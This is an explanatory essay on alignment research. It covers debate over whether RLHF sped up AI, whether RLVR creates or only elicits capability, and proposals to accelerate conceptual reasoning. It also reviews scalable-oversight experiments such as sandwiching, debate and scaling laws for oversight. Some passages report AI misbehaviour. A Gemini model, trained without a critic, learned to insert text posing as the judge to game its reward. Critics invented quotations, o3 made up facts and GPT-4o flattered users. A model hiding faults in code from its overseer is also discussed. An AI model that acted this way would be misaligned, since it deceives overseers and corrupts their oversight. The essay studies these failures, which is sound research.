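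Christiano did not think the work had sped up AI by much. He wrote that RLHF was not yet important to companies' profits because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have built it by the time it became important. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate what models could do, which would make progress slower at first and more abrupt later. In a footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten. He thought this work might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

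Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He counted Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked, as the only other leading lab with its own RLHF system.

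Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. The earlier models were for developers, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and made it free and easy to try. Most people had not noticed how good language models had become, so the surprise spread quickly. The underlying model was also stronger than GPT-3. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Elsewhere, he blamed the hype on the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, pointing out that Anthropic had earlier trained much the same kind of assistant and used it for research without creating any excitement.

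About 73% of the time, raters preferred the full InstructGPT model to the version that only imitated demonstrations, so reinforcement learning did make a noticeable difference. But a preference rate measures how often one answer wins, not by how much, and Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. Another commenter observed that an instruction-following version of GPT-3.5 had been available to developers before ChatGPT without becoming as popular, which supports Christiano's view that the chat format was important.

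Habryka found his best counterexample a few weeks later, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for its aggressive replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, companies without RLHF would have had to sell something like Sydney, which was not a viable product. A third participant in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. Sydney is weak evidence for either side because these arguments relied on guesses about how Microsoft had trained it.

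Habryka had a better point about the claim that others would have built RLHF anyway. He recalled that people working on RLHF had earlier justified it to him by saying that it probably would not happen without them. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to build it, and that the benefit was to have it sooner and move on to the next problem. This is consistent, but the benefit and the harm then both come from the same head start, and the benefit depends on what researchers did with it. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work had gone poorly on GPT-3 and seemed to work only with later models. Debate, for example, needed models about 100 times more powerful than he had expected before it gave interesting results. He considered this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, since researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and studied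 something else in the meantime.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the amount of new investment than they first appeared to. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so his estimate of $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does. His $10 billion would also exceed Cotra's threshold of $100 of AI investment per dollar spent on alignment, unless the alignment work responsible had cost at least $100 million.

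### Weighing safety progress against faster AI

Some people in the field rejected Christiano's type of defence altogether. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argued that speeding up AI requires far stronger evidence of a benefit than people usually ask for. Its examples of inadequate excuses included the claim that others would soon do the same work, and the claim that holding back leads to a nastier surprise later. Christiano responded with a calculation about safety research as a whole, which needs three inputs:

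- the share of AI researchers who work on safety, which he put at 1% to 10%
- their accidental effect on capabilities, as a fraction of the effect they would have if they worked on capabilities directly, which he put at 10%
- the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, relative to the good of speeding up safety by a month, which he put at 10

Suppose the share is 10%. In a month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress. They also advance capabilities by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 months, or about seven hours. Since faster capabilities count ten times as heavily, the harm cancels 0.1 months of safety progress, leaving a net gain of 0.9 months. The table shows the results for other inputs.

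| Share of researchers on safety | Accidental effect on capabilities | Relative harm of faster progress | Harm as a multiple of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 1,000% | 10 | 1 |

The accidental effect determines whether the result is positive or negative, because people disagree about it more than about any other input. At a 10% share, safety research breaks even if its practitioners speed up capabilities exactly as much as they would by working on capabilities full time. Christiano's impression was that many people in the safety community believed the effect was about this large, and often had in mind one ten times larger for good alignment work. A change in the relative harm could also reverse the result, but with his other figures it would have to rise from 10 to more than 100.

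Christiano thought even the lower figures in the table overstated the problem. He estimated that capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of progress toward powerful AI, because better chips and experience with products also matter. He put the harm at about 1% of the benefit. He thought avoiding every topic with side effects would do much more harm, since researchers crowded into the remaining topics would get in one another's way.

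His 10% is an average over the whole field, however, so one project could still have had an enormous effect. Habryka believed RLHF was such a project. Someone who agrees with him about ChatGPT can accept Christiano's calculation for safety research in general and still think RLHF did more harm than good. Christiano thought a more plausible candidate was the training of GPT-3, which some people concerned about safety had deliberately pursued as a big advance in capabilities. Cotra's rule against making the model larger would have excluded training GPT-3 but not InstructGPT.

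The calculation also holds only if a month of safety work produces a month of real progress on safety. If RLHF mostly teaches models to look good, the benefit shrinks, and even a small boost to capabilities may outweigh it. Christiano suspected that many objections to side effects actually came from doubt that the work helps. If so, he wrote, critics should argue that directly, because work that doesn't help would be a bad project even if it had no effect on capabilities.

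### RLHF since 2023

Other companies soon adopted the method. Later in 2023, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a survey of the method's weaknesses, described it as the central way of fine-tuning the most advanced language models. This fits Christiano's prediction that everyone would eventually use RLHF, but it cannot show how long other companies would have taken without OpenAI's example. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which has become a major source of new capabilities.

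As RLHF became standard practice, it lost some of its standing as alignment research. One commenter who doubted that it had done much to cause the AI race still said that a new paper making RLHF twice as data-efficient would basically be a capabilities paper. The dangers of training on approval have also become more familiar, notably in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Christiano had warned in his defence of RLHF that improving it was not automatically alignment work. He was more excited about training models to answer correctly where their supervisors cannot easily judge the answers, and about fixing cases where a model seems to know something it does not tell its users.

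## Step-by-step reasoning and capability gains without a larger model

In 2021, Cotra's rule against making the model larger excluded the main way companies made language models more capable. It excludes much less now. Since 2022, much of the progress has come from getting models to write out their reasoning before they answer, first with a prompt and later with reinforcement learning, neither of which adds parameters.

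### From a prompt to a training method

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it produces, so it can do little to solve a long word problem if it has to answer in its first few tokens. If it first writes out 200 tokens of intermediate steps, it runs 200 more times, and each run can use the tokens from earlier runs. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

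Early in 2022, a team at Google put a few worked examples into the prompt, and its largest model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 18% to 57%. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised scores without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. With this change, the score of one of OpenAI's instruction-following models rose from 10% to 41% on GSM8K and from 18% to 79% on an easier set of arithmetic problems. Those five words could not have taught the model arithmetic, so they elicited an ability it already had, which an ordinary test would have badly underestimated.

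A prompt can only bring out ways of reasoning that the model has already learned. OpenAI set out to train models to reason better. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalled in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 the company got the first results that gave it confidence in scaling this training. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to grasp that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves.

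OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first try on the AIME, a hard qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI did not publish the size of either model, so R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a clearer example. DeepSeek took a base model it had already built and applied only reinforcement learning, which raised its AIME score from 16% to 71% without changing the number of parameters.

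The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A common version then compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. No rater has to read the attempts, so developers can repeat this on as many problems as they have the computing power for.

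Companies can now use more compute for reinforcement learning and for letting the finished model think longer about each question, and neither changes the parameter count. Reasoning training would still fail Cotra's test of difficulty, because a program can check the answers. But an unchanged parameter count does not show that a project left capability alone, since R1-Zero became more capable without adding parameters.

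### Counting successes over many tries

One could still argue that the base model was able to solve these problems all along, and that training only made it reliable. Researchers test this by giving the base model many tries. The measure they use, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

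A model that solves a problem in 2% of tries has about a 13% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.98^100), so it succeeds at least once in 100 tries about 87% of the time. With ten tries, the figure is only 18%. If training raises its success rate on a single try to 87%, the trained model is as likely to succeed in one try as the base model was in 100, and it is fair to say that it has become reliable at something it could already do.

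*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the two possibilities. Training improves efficiency on a problem if both the base model and the trained model can solve it, but the trained model succeeds more often on a single try. Training expands capability if the trained model can solve at least one problem that the base model could not solve in any number of tries. Read literally, the second definition is almost impossible to satisfy, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability and so would eventually produce any proof by chance. In practice, researchers stop after about a few hundred tries, and their conclusion can depend on where they stop.

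Training can also make a model unable to find solutions it could find before. The invented figures below show how a model can improve when it gets one attempt at each problem but get worse when it gets many.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, success on one try | 50% | 95% |
| Problem B, success on one try | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one try | 26% | 47.5% |
| Average, at least one success in 100 tries | 93% | 50% |

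### What the tests found

Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on several sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models had overtaken them by the time k reached the tens or hundreds. This suggests that training had mostly shifted probability towards solutions the base models could already produce. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised pass@k, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate. That makes sense, because the stronger model supplies knowledge that the base model lacks.

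One objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are right. On this stricter measure, RLVR improved reasoning at every value of k. But judging reasoning is much harder to automate than checking a number.

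ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, argued that earlier experiments had trained models too briefly and on too narrow a range of problems. Its researchers trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, so Yue's pattern may be typical only of subjects such as mathematics, in which base models have already had a lot of practice. But *The Invisible Leash* (2025), which also covered subjects outside mathematics, found that RLVR as developers then practised it mainly preserved the range of problems a base model could solve.

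An average can hide both gains and losses, so some of the 2026 work tracks individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) identified problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries, then retested the model on them during training. A fair number became solvable, including some from a test not used in training. But as training went on, the model lost the ability to solve more and more other problems, which offset the gain. When trained only on problems it had failed in all eight tries, the model did better than the base model on difficult tests that allowed 256 tries per problem.

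This is the best evidence that RLVR can add ability, but 256 failures do not prove that a model was unable to solve a problem. If its true success rate is 1 in 1,000, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 tries without any training. Some of the newly solved problems could therefore be luck. The result for training on the hardest problems is more convincing because the total rose in that case.

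*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines problems that models can no longer solve after RLVR. It finds that RLVR helps when the model's most common answer to a problem is right, but does harm when the right answer is rare, because strengthening the common answer can displace the rare one. Extra tries are most useful on problems with rare right answers, so a trained model can do better on a single try but be less useful in a system that searches through many attempts. The paper's own version of RLVR is designed to preserve the model's ability to solve such problems, and most of its advantage came from doing so. The paper recommends that developers report which problems the base model could solve and the trained model cannot.

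Training may enable a model to solve new problems by making it more reliable at steps it can already do, without teaching it any new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of getting every step right falls exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 70,000 tries. If practice on easier problems raises the rate for each step to 95%, it will succeed about once in 13. A test with 256 tries would almost certainly show this as a new ability, even though the base model could already do every step.

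Easier problems matter because a model learns nothing from the hardest ones at first. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they all score the same as the average, so training does not favour any of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason standard RLVR rarely gets beyond the base model's limits. Its remedy, as its title indicates, is a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training problems.

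*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked models' internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can link to particular kinds of reasoning. Thirteen features showed no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and the paper takes this as direct evidence that RLVR builds new abilities. The evidence is weaker than that, because if the base model used some form of reasoning once in a thousand attempts, the corresponding feature would also have averaged close to zero.

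*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It classes training as elicitation when it makes a rare but reachable solution common. On this account, whether reinforcement learning creates capability depends on what else the training includes. It helps to do so when combined with search, interaction with an environment or new information that leads the model to make attempts it would not otherwise have made. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary RLVR on mathematics mostly makes models more reliable, and that longer or better-targeted training also extends what they can do. Most of that evidence comes from fairly small models that anyone can download, so it may understate what the leading companies achieve with much more compute.

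The 50-step problem shows why the distinction may matter less than it seems. The base model arguably had the ability all along, but nobody could have used it without 70,000 tries and a way to recognise the right answer. Such a search is possible when a program can check the answers. For a task such as medical advice, where answers are hard to check, no one could pick the single good one out of 70,000. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a model has a capability only if some reasonable prompt elicits it, so the base model lacks this one. Training that makes such answers common has, for all practical purposes, added a capability.

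### Advancing only the skills that safety needs

Some safety researchers now want to make models more capable on purpose, but only at skills that alignment research needs. They argue that these skills are narrow and that AI companies neglect them. Much of the 2026 debate is about whether such skills can be kept narrow.

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny give one reason for wanting this in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* They expect that people may eventually have to let AI systems do virtually all the work of building safer successors and making strategic decisions. They think doing this in a rush would be very dangerous and that buying more time would be much better. If it has to happen, they want the systems to be only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme (secretly work against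 the people they serve). The job requires good judgement on messy conceptual questions whose answers nobody can check. If researchers can improve that judgement faster than general ability, people can hand over the work to a weaker and safer system.

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, suggested making AI systems better at strategy. He had previously hoped to make them better at philosophy, but came to think this might be too hard. He preferred strategy because the goal is clearer and high-level strategy builds on simpler kinds that are easier to train. A system that was good enough at strategy might conclude that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous, and help people arrange a pause. Dai warned that this could backfire if the system were misaligned, because better strategy would also help it take over.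 One commenter expected strategic competence to keep pace with general ability anyway. Another said that plenty of people already understand the danger and lack only the power to coordinate the world.

A group at Redwood Research has begun to build tools for such work. It calls the skill conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions that no experiment or proof can settle. The group first announced its dataset, which pairs positions with critiques of them, in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*. Experts score the critiques for qualities such as strength, clarity and correctness, and sometimes spend more than half an hour on one. The group shared only about half of its first thousand critiques, mainly with people and organisations whose work it already knew or could easily assess.

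In August 2026 the group published three benchmarks and a combined score, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe:

- LMCA, which counts for 60% of the score, tests whether a model judges arguments as the experts do. It contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions.
- ACCoRD (20%) tests consistency. A model that gives one probability for A should not give a higher one for A and B together.
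- DTBench (20%) has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about situations in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model deals with copies of itself.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, where 0 is random guessing and the researchers put the realistic ceiling at about 91.

These results partly support both sides. The scores of each company's most capable model at the time have risen steadily since late 2024, which suggests that the skill improves along with other abilities. But for Anthropic, Meta and Google, the model that did best on many other benchmarks was not the company's best on this one, so the skill does not follow general ability exactly. The main weakness of the index is that one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the LMCA arguments. Other people agreed with Cooper's ratings far more than the models did, but they came from the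 same small circle, so a model that learned to match the ratings might have learned only that circle's taste.

### Will the gains stay narrow?

Critics of this programme argue that the same weaknesses hold back alignment research and ordinary AI research. Today's models have poor judgement about what to believe, handle messy concepts badly and are unreliable where nobody can check the answer. A model without these weaknesses would also be better at inventing new architectures and training methods. Faster progress would leave less time for work that AI can do little to speed up, such as campaigning for a pause.

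The critics' favourite example is the prompt "Let's think step by step". It looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, and might have appealed to someone who wanted better philosophy. But it worked on almost everything, and it helped to inspire the training that produced reasoning models. Similarly, if someone finds a method that brings out good philosophical argument, companies could use it to bring out better research ideas. The critics also cite cases in which training on logic puzzles improved scores on unrelated mathematics tests.

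Defenders accept that methods often spread, but point out that researchers can improve a skill without inventing a method. They can record philosophers' discussions, write better test questions, or do the tedious work of adapting an existing technique to philosophy. Teaching a model a rare language would make it much better at debating ethics in that language, but not much better at doing so in English. Defenders also say that people who train models for a living usually find that training in one domain does not carry over very far, although longer reasoning and instruction-following were exceptions.

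They also argue from how RLVR works. In mathematics, a company can generate an enormous number of attempts and reward the rare one that contains a clever new idea, because a program can recognise it. In philosophy, nobody could find that attempt among all the confused ones, so researchers have to use cruder methods, such as asking another model to grade the answers. Companies have little reason to use these methods for mathematics or programming, where they have something better. This is a good answer to the step-by-step example, as long as the cruder methods really are worse for checkable tasks. It is less reassuring about AI research itself, which partly consists of choosing directions that no program can score.

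Defenders also argue that a small group can add little to general skills because companies already spend so much on improving them. Critics respond that if philosophical reasoning is easy to improve and overlaps heavily with general ability, companies must have missed easy gains in general ability despite this spending. Defenders answer that the overlap is small. They report that narrow philosophical tasks often improve with a little effort, sometimes only a better prompt, and that parts of moral philosophy and decision theory have almost nothing to do with predicting the world. The argument about companies' spending therefore depends on how large the overlap is and cannot show that it is small.

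Some critics doubt that lack of skill is what prevents people from handing alignment research to a model. People also need to trust the model, and current models still flatter users and sometimes deceive them. These critics argue that more capable models may become good at the research anyway, so safety researchers should work on trust directly. Defenders reply that today's models are aligned enough for better reasoning to make them more useful now, and that these models can then help with the work on trust.

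*A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, a LessWrong post by williawa (27 November 2026), is the most direct criticism of the programme. It argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned but don't scheme, largely because they are weak at conceptual reasoning. To form a secret long-term plan, a model has to reason well about its own goals and situation. Improving that reasoning would therefore produce schemers earlier relative to other abilities, leaving people less time to get useful work from models that are safe because they are muddled. The post was a reply to a Redwood essay, which had already named scheming as a more important danger than faster AI but predicted that better conceptual reasoning would help safety more than it helped scheming. Neither side has shown which effect is larger.

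### What would settle it

Much of the disagreement about overlap could be tested by experiment. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same amount of further training, one on conceptual arguments and the other on ordinary material, then compare them on new philosophical questions and on held-out tests of mathematics, programming and AI research. A large gain in philosophy with almost none elsewhere would support the defenders. At least one prominent critic has said they would change their mind if a narrow skill were improved by a method that could not be reused elsewhere. The experiment would therefore also have to test for reuse, with a second team trying to adapt the method to AI research, since a method might look narrow only because nobody has tried it on anything else.

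Ordinary training runs also provide some evidence. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* suggests that RLVR may make models worse at philosophy by narrowing the range of ideas they produce and teaching them to guess confidently. When a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both earn zero, a model loses nothing by guessing. The essay cites OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to factual questions about people 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. It proposes testing saved copies of a model from before and after each kind of training. If philosophical ability fell while mathematical ability improved, that would show the two skills can be separated. If both rose, the critics' case would be stronger, though deliberate training might still separate the skills.

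Neither experiment would answer williawa, who objects to the skill itself, even if it had no effect on AI research. To address that objection, the short blog post *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* usefully proposes measuring whether each improvement in reasoning, such as more consistent probabilities, also makes a model more willing or able to deceive. Tests of whether the model gets better at finding weaknesses in the systems that monitor it would be especially informative, since companies have little reason to train that skill and a safety project might be the main cause of any improvement. A reassuring result would apply only to models about as capable as those tested, but the worry is about the point at which a stronger model's reasoning becomes good enough to sustain a plan of its own.

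## Non-experts supervising models that know more than they do

Sandwiching is practice for tasks where nobody can check the answers, unlike reasoning training, which depends on a program that can. So non-experts supervise the model, and experts only judge the result. Since 2022, researchers have tried to help the non-experts by having them talk with the model and by having two copies of it debate. A newer method tells the model how good its supervision is.

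### Answering questions with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an early test from Anthropic, gave people multiple-choice questions and a chatbot with 52 billion parameters that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exams, and the others from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes, so they needed the model to find the relevant passages. They answered 100 questions with the chatbot and a different 100 without it.

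| Correct answers (%) | Exam questions | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked plainly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

With the model's help, individual participants closed between half and two thirds of the gap between their unaided scores and the experts' scores. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer choice separately and cleared the conversation in between, so earlier replies would not influence later ones.

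Nobody trained the model, so its capability stayed fixed. This also made the experiment easier than Cotra's version, in which the non-experts have to train the model. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants saw the right answer after each question, which would be impossible when supervising a superhuman model. The researchers also excluded the best participant in each of the two groups of five, because these two scored 84% and 89% without help and could hardly count as non-experts. That left four people per task. When their vote on an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

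Much of the gain may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Confirmation bias*, where they reanalysed the exam data and found that participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one turn with the model. Participants may just have had longer conversations about harder questions, but a rough calculation supports the suggestion. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four choices will score about 57.2%, as the unaided participants did. If they accept the model's answer instead of guessing, and it is right 57.2% of the time on those questions too, they will score 75.6%. The assisted participants scored 75.4%. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, somewhat below the actual 76.8%.

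A person who follows this strategy never has to judge whether the model is right. The strategy also becomes less useful as models improve, because there are fewer questions that the person can answer and the model cannot. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments on human-AI teams, which found that when the AI was better than the people, the team usually did worse than the AI alone.

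Recchia and colleagues also had 192 people discuss difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments did not help overall, although it did help on questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

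Some newer work uses experts again. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people with little software development experience guide a model as it writes the requirements for a program, and experts judge how well the document matches what those people wanted. This task is closer to Cotra's fuzzy tasks than a multiple-choice exam is.

### Debate over a hidden text

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. If it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, the best way to win is to tell the truth. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong in half the cases. Consultancy represents the worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true answers from those that only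 sound true.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), from New York University, used people as debaters, many of them from the university's debate team. The debaters had read a QuALITY story that the judge had not, and they could quote short passages from it, which the software marked as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then used a similar set-up with language models as debaters.

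| Experiment | Debaters or adviser | Judges | Judge alone (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Debate between people worked well even though the judges saw only about 3.5% of each story. GPT-4 gave no such benefit in 2023, partly because it argued so badly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human advisers defended wrong answers much more convincingly, fooling the judge 40% of the time.

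Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when the researchers used the same method to make consultants more persuasive. This is the best evidence from the early experiments that debate could improve as models do, though the debaters had already received RLHF training that encourages honesty.

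### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine sets of questions, using weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but this is a weak test because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In a harder test, against judges answering alone, debate did better when the debaters had a text that the judges could not see. When nothing was hidden, as in mathematics or logic problems, judges moderately weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate, and the weakest judge did worse with it.

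Later work identified some conditions under which debate can help without a hidden text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. The paper scored judges with equal weight on recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It had no effect in the other two.

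In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those from consultancies but only 16% to 31% of those from debates. The two conditions always held or failed together, so it is impossible to tell from five pairings which one matters more. Essentially all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, not from later rebuttals.

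*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces debate with a method in which advisers try to settle their disagreements step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with this method than with debate. Stronger judges did about 3 points worse, perhaps because they could learn more from the conflict.

The largest recent test with human judges is more favourable to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and they had no source that was hidden from the judges. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single adviser replaced the debate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

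Random guessing would score 50%, so these judges were still wrong very often. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its rise may have been regression to the mean. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for model judges in the same project were mixed. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they were not very weak judges. The researchers therefore also instructed models to start from a false belief about the subject. Debate helped some of them recover, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under this instruction was lower with debate (8.1%) than without it (13.1%).

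People may also be less likely to abandon a correct answer after a debate than after a consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Among those who started with mainstream views, 8.6% switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after a consultancy.

### Training the debaters

In these experiments, debate only informed the judge, but Irving and colleagues had proposed it as a way to train AI systems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model this way on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure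 the results.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Sixty percent of the way through training, almost all its solutions included text written to look as if it came from the judge or a critic. Its scores from the judge kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). The steadiness matters more than the two extra points because, on a task with no answer key, developers could not tell when accuracy had begun to fall and they should stop training.

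The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because the judge favoured long arguments. Without a limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time. They think that models trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic started to invent quotations. Letting the first model reply partly made up for the judge's weakness, so rebuttals may be useful in training even though Elasky and colleagues found no use for them in judging finished answers.

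This project is less clearly separate from commercial work than Bowman's. It made the model better at mathematics, and any company that uses one model to grade another has a reason to stop the grader from being fooled. Companies also have a reason to use a weaker judge, such as last year's model, because it is cheaper, although Cotra had expected them to have little interest in deliberately making supervision harder.

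### As the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well weaker models can supervise much stronger ones. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent, and rated them with the Elo system from chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

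An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance. Each rating measures skill at one game, which may rise faster or slower than general ability. In the debate game, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters, which favours oversight. In a game about hiding faults in code, general ability helped the model planting the fault much more than the one looking for it.

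The researchers then considered a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain works only if every link does, so three links that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. Adding links, however, narrows the gap in ability at each one. The researchers estimated the chance of success using the best number of links for each game and a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final model. It was 51.7% for debate, 10.0% for the hidden faults and 13.5% for Mafia, a party game about secret identities. These figures were lower for stronger systems.

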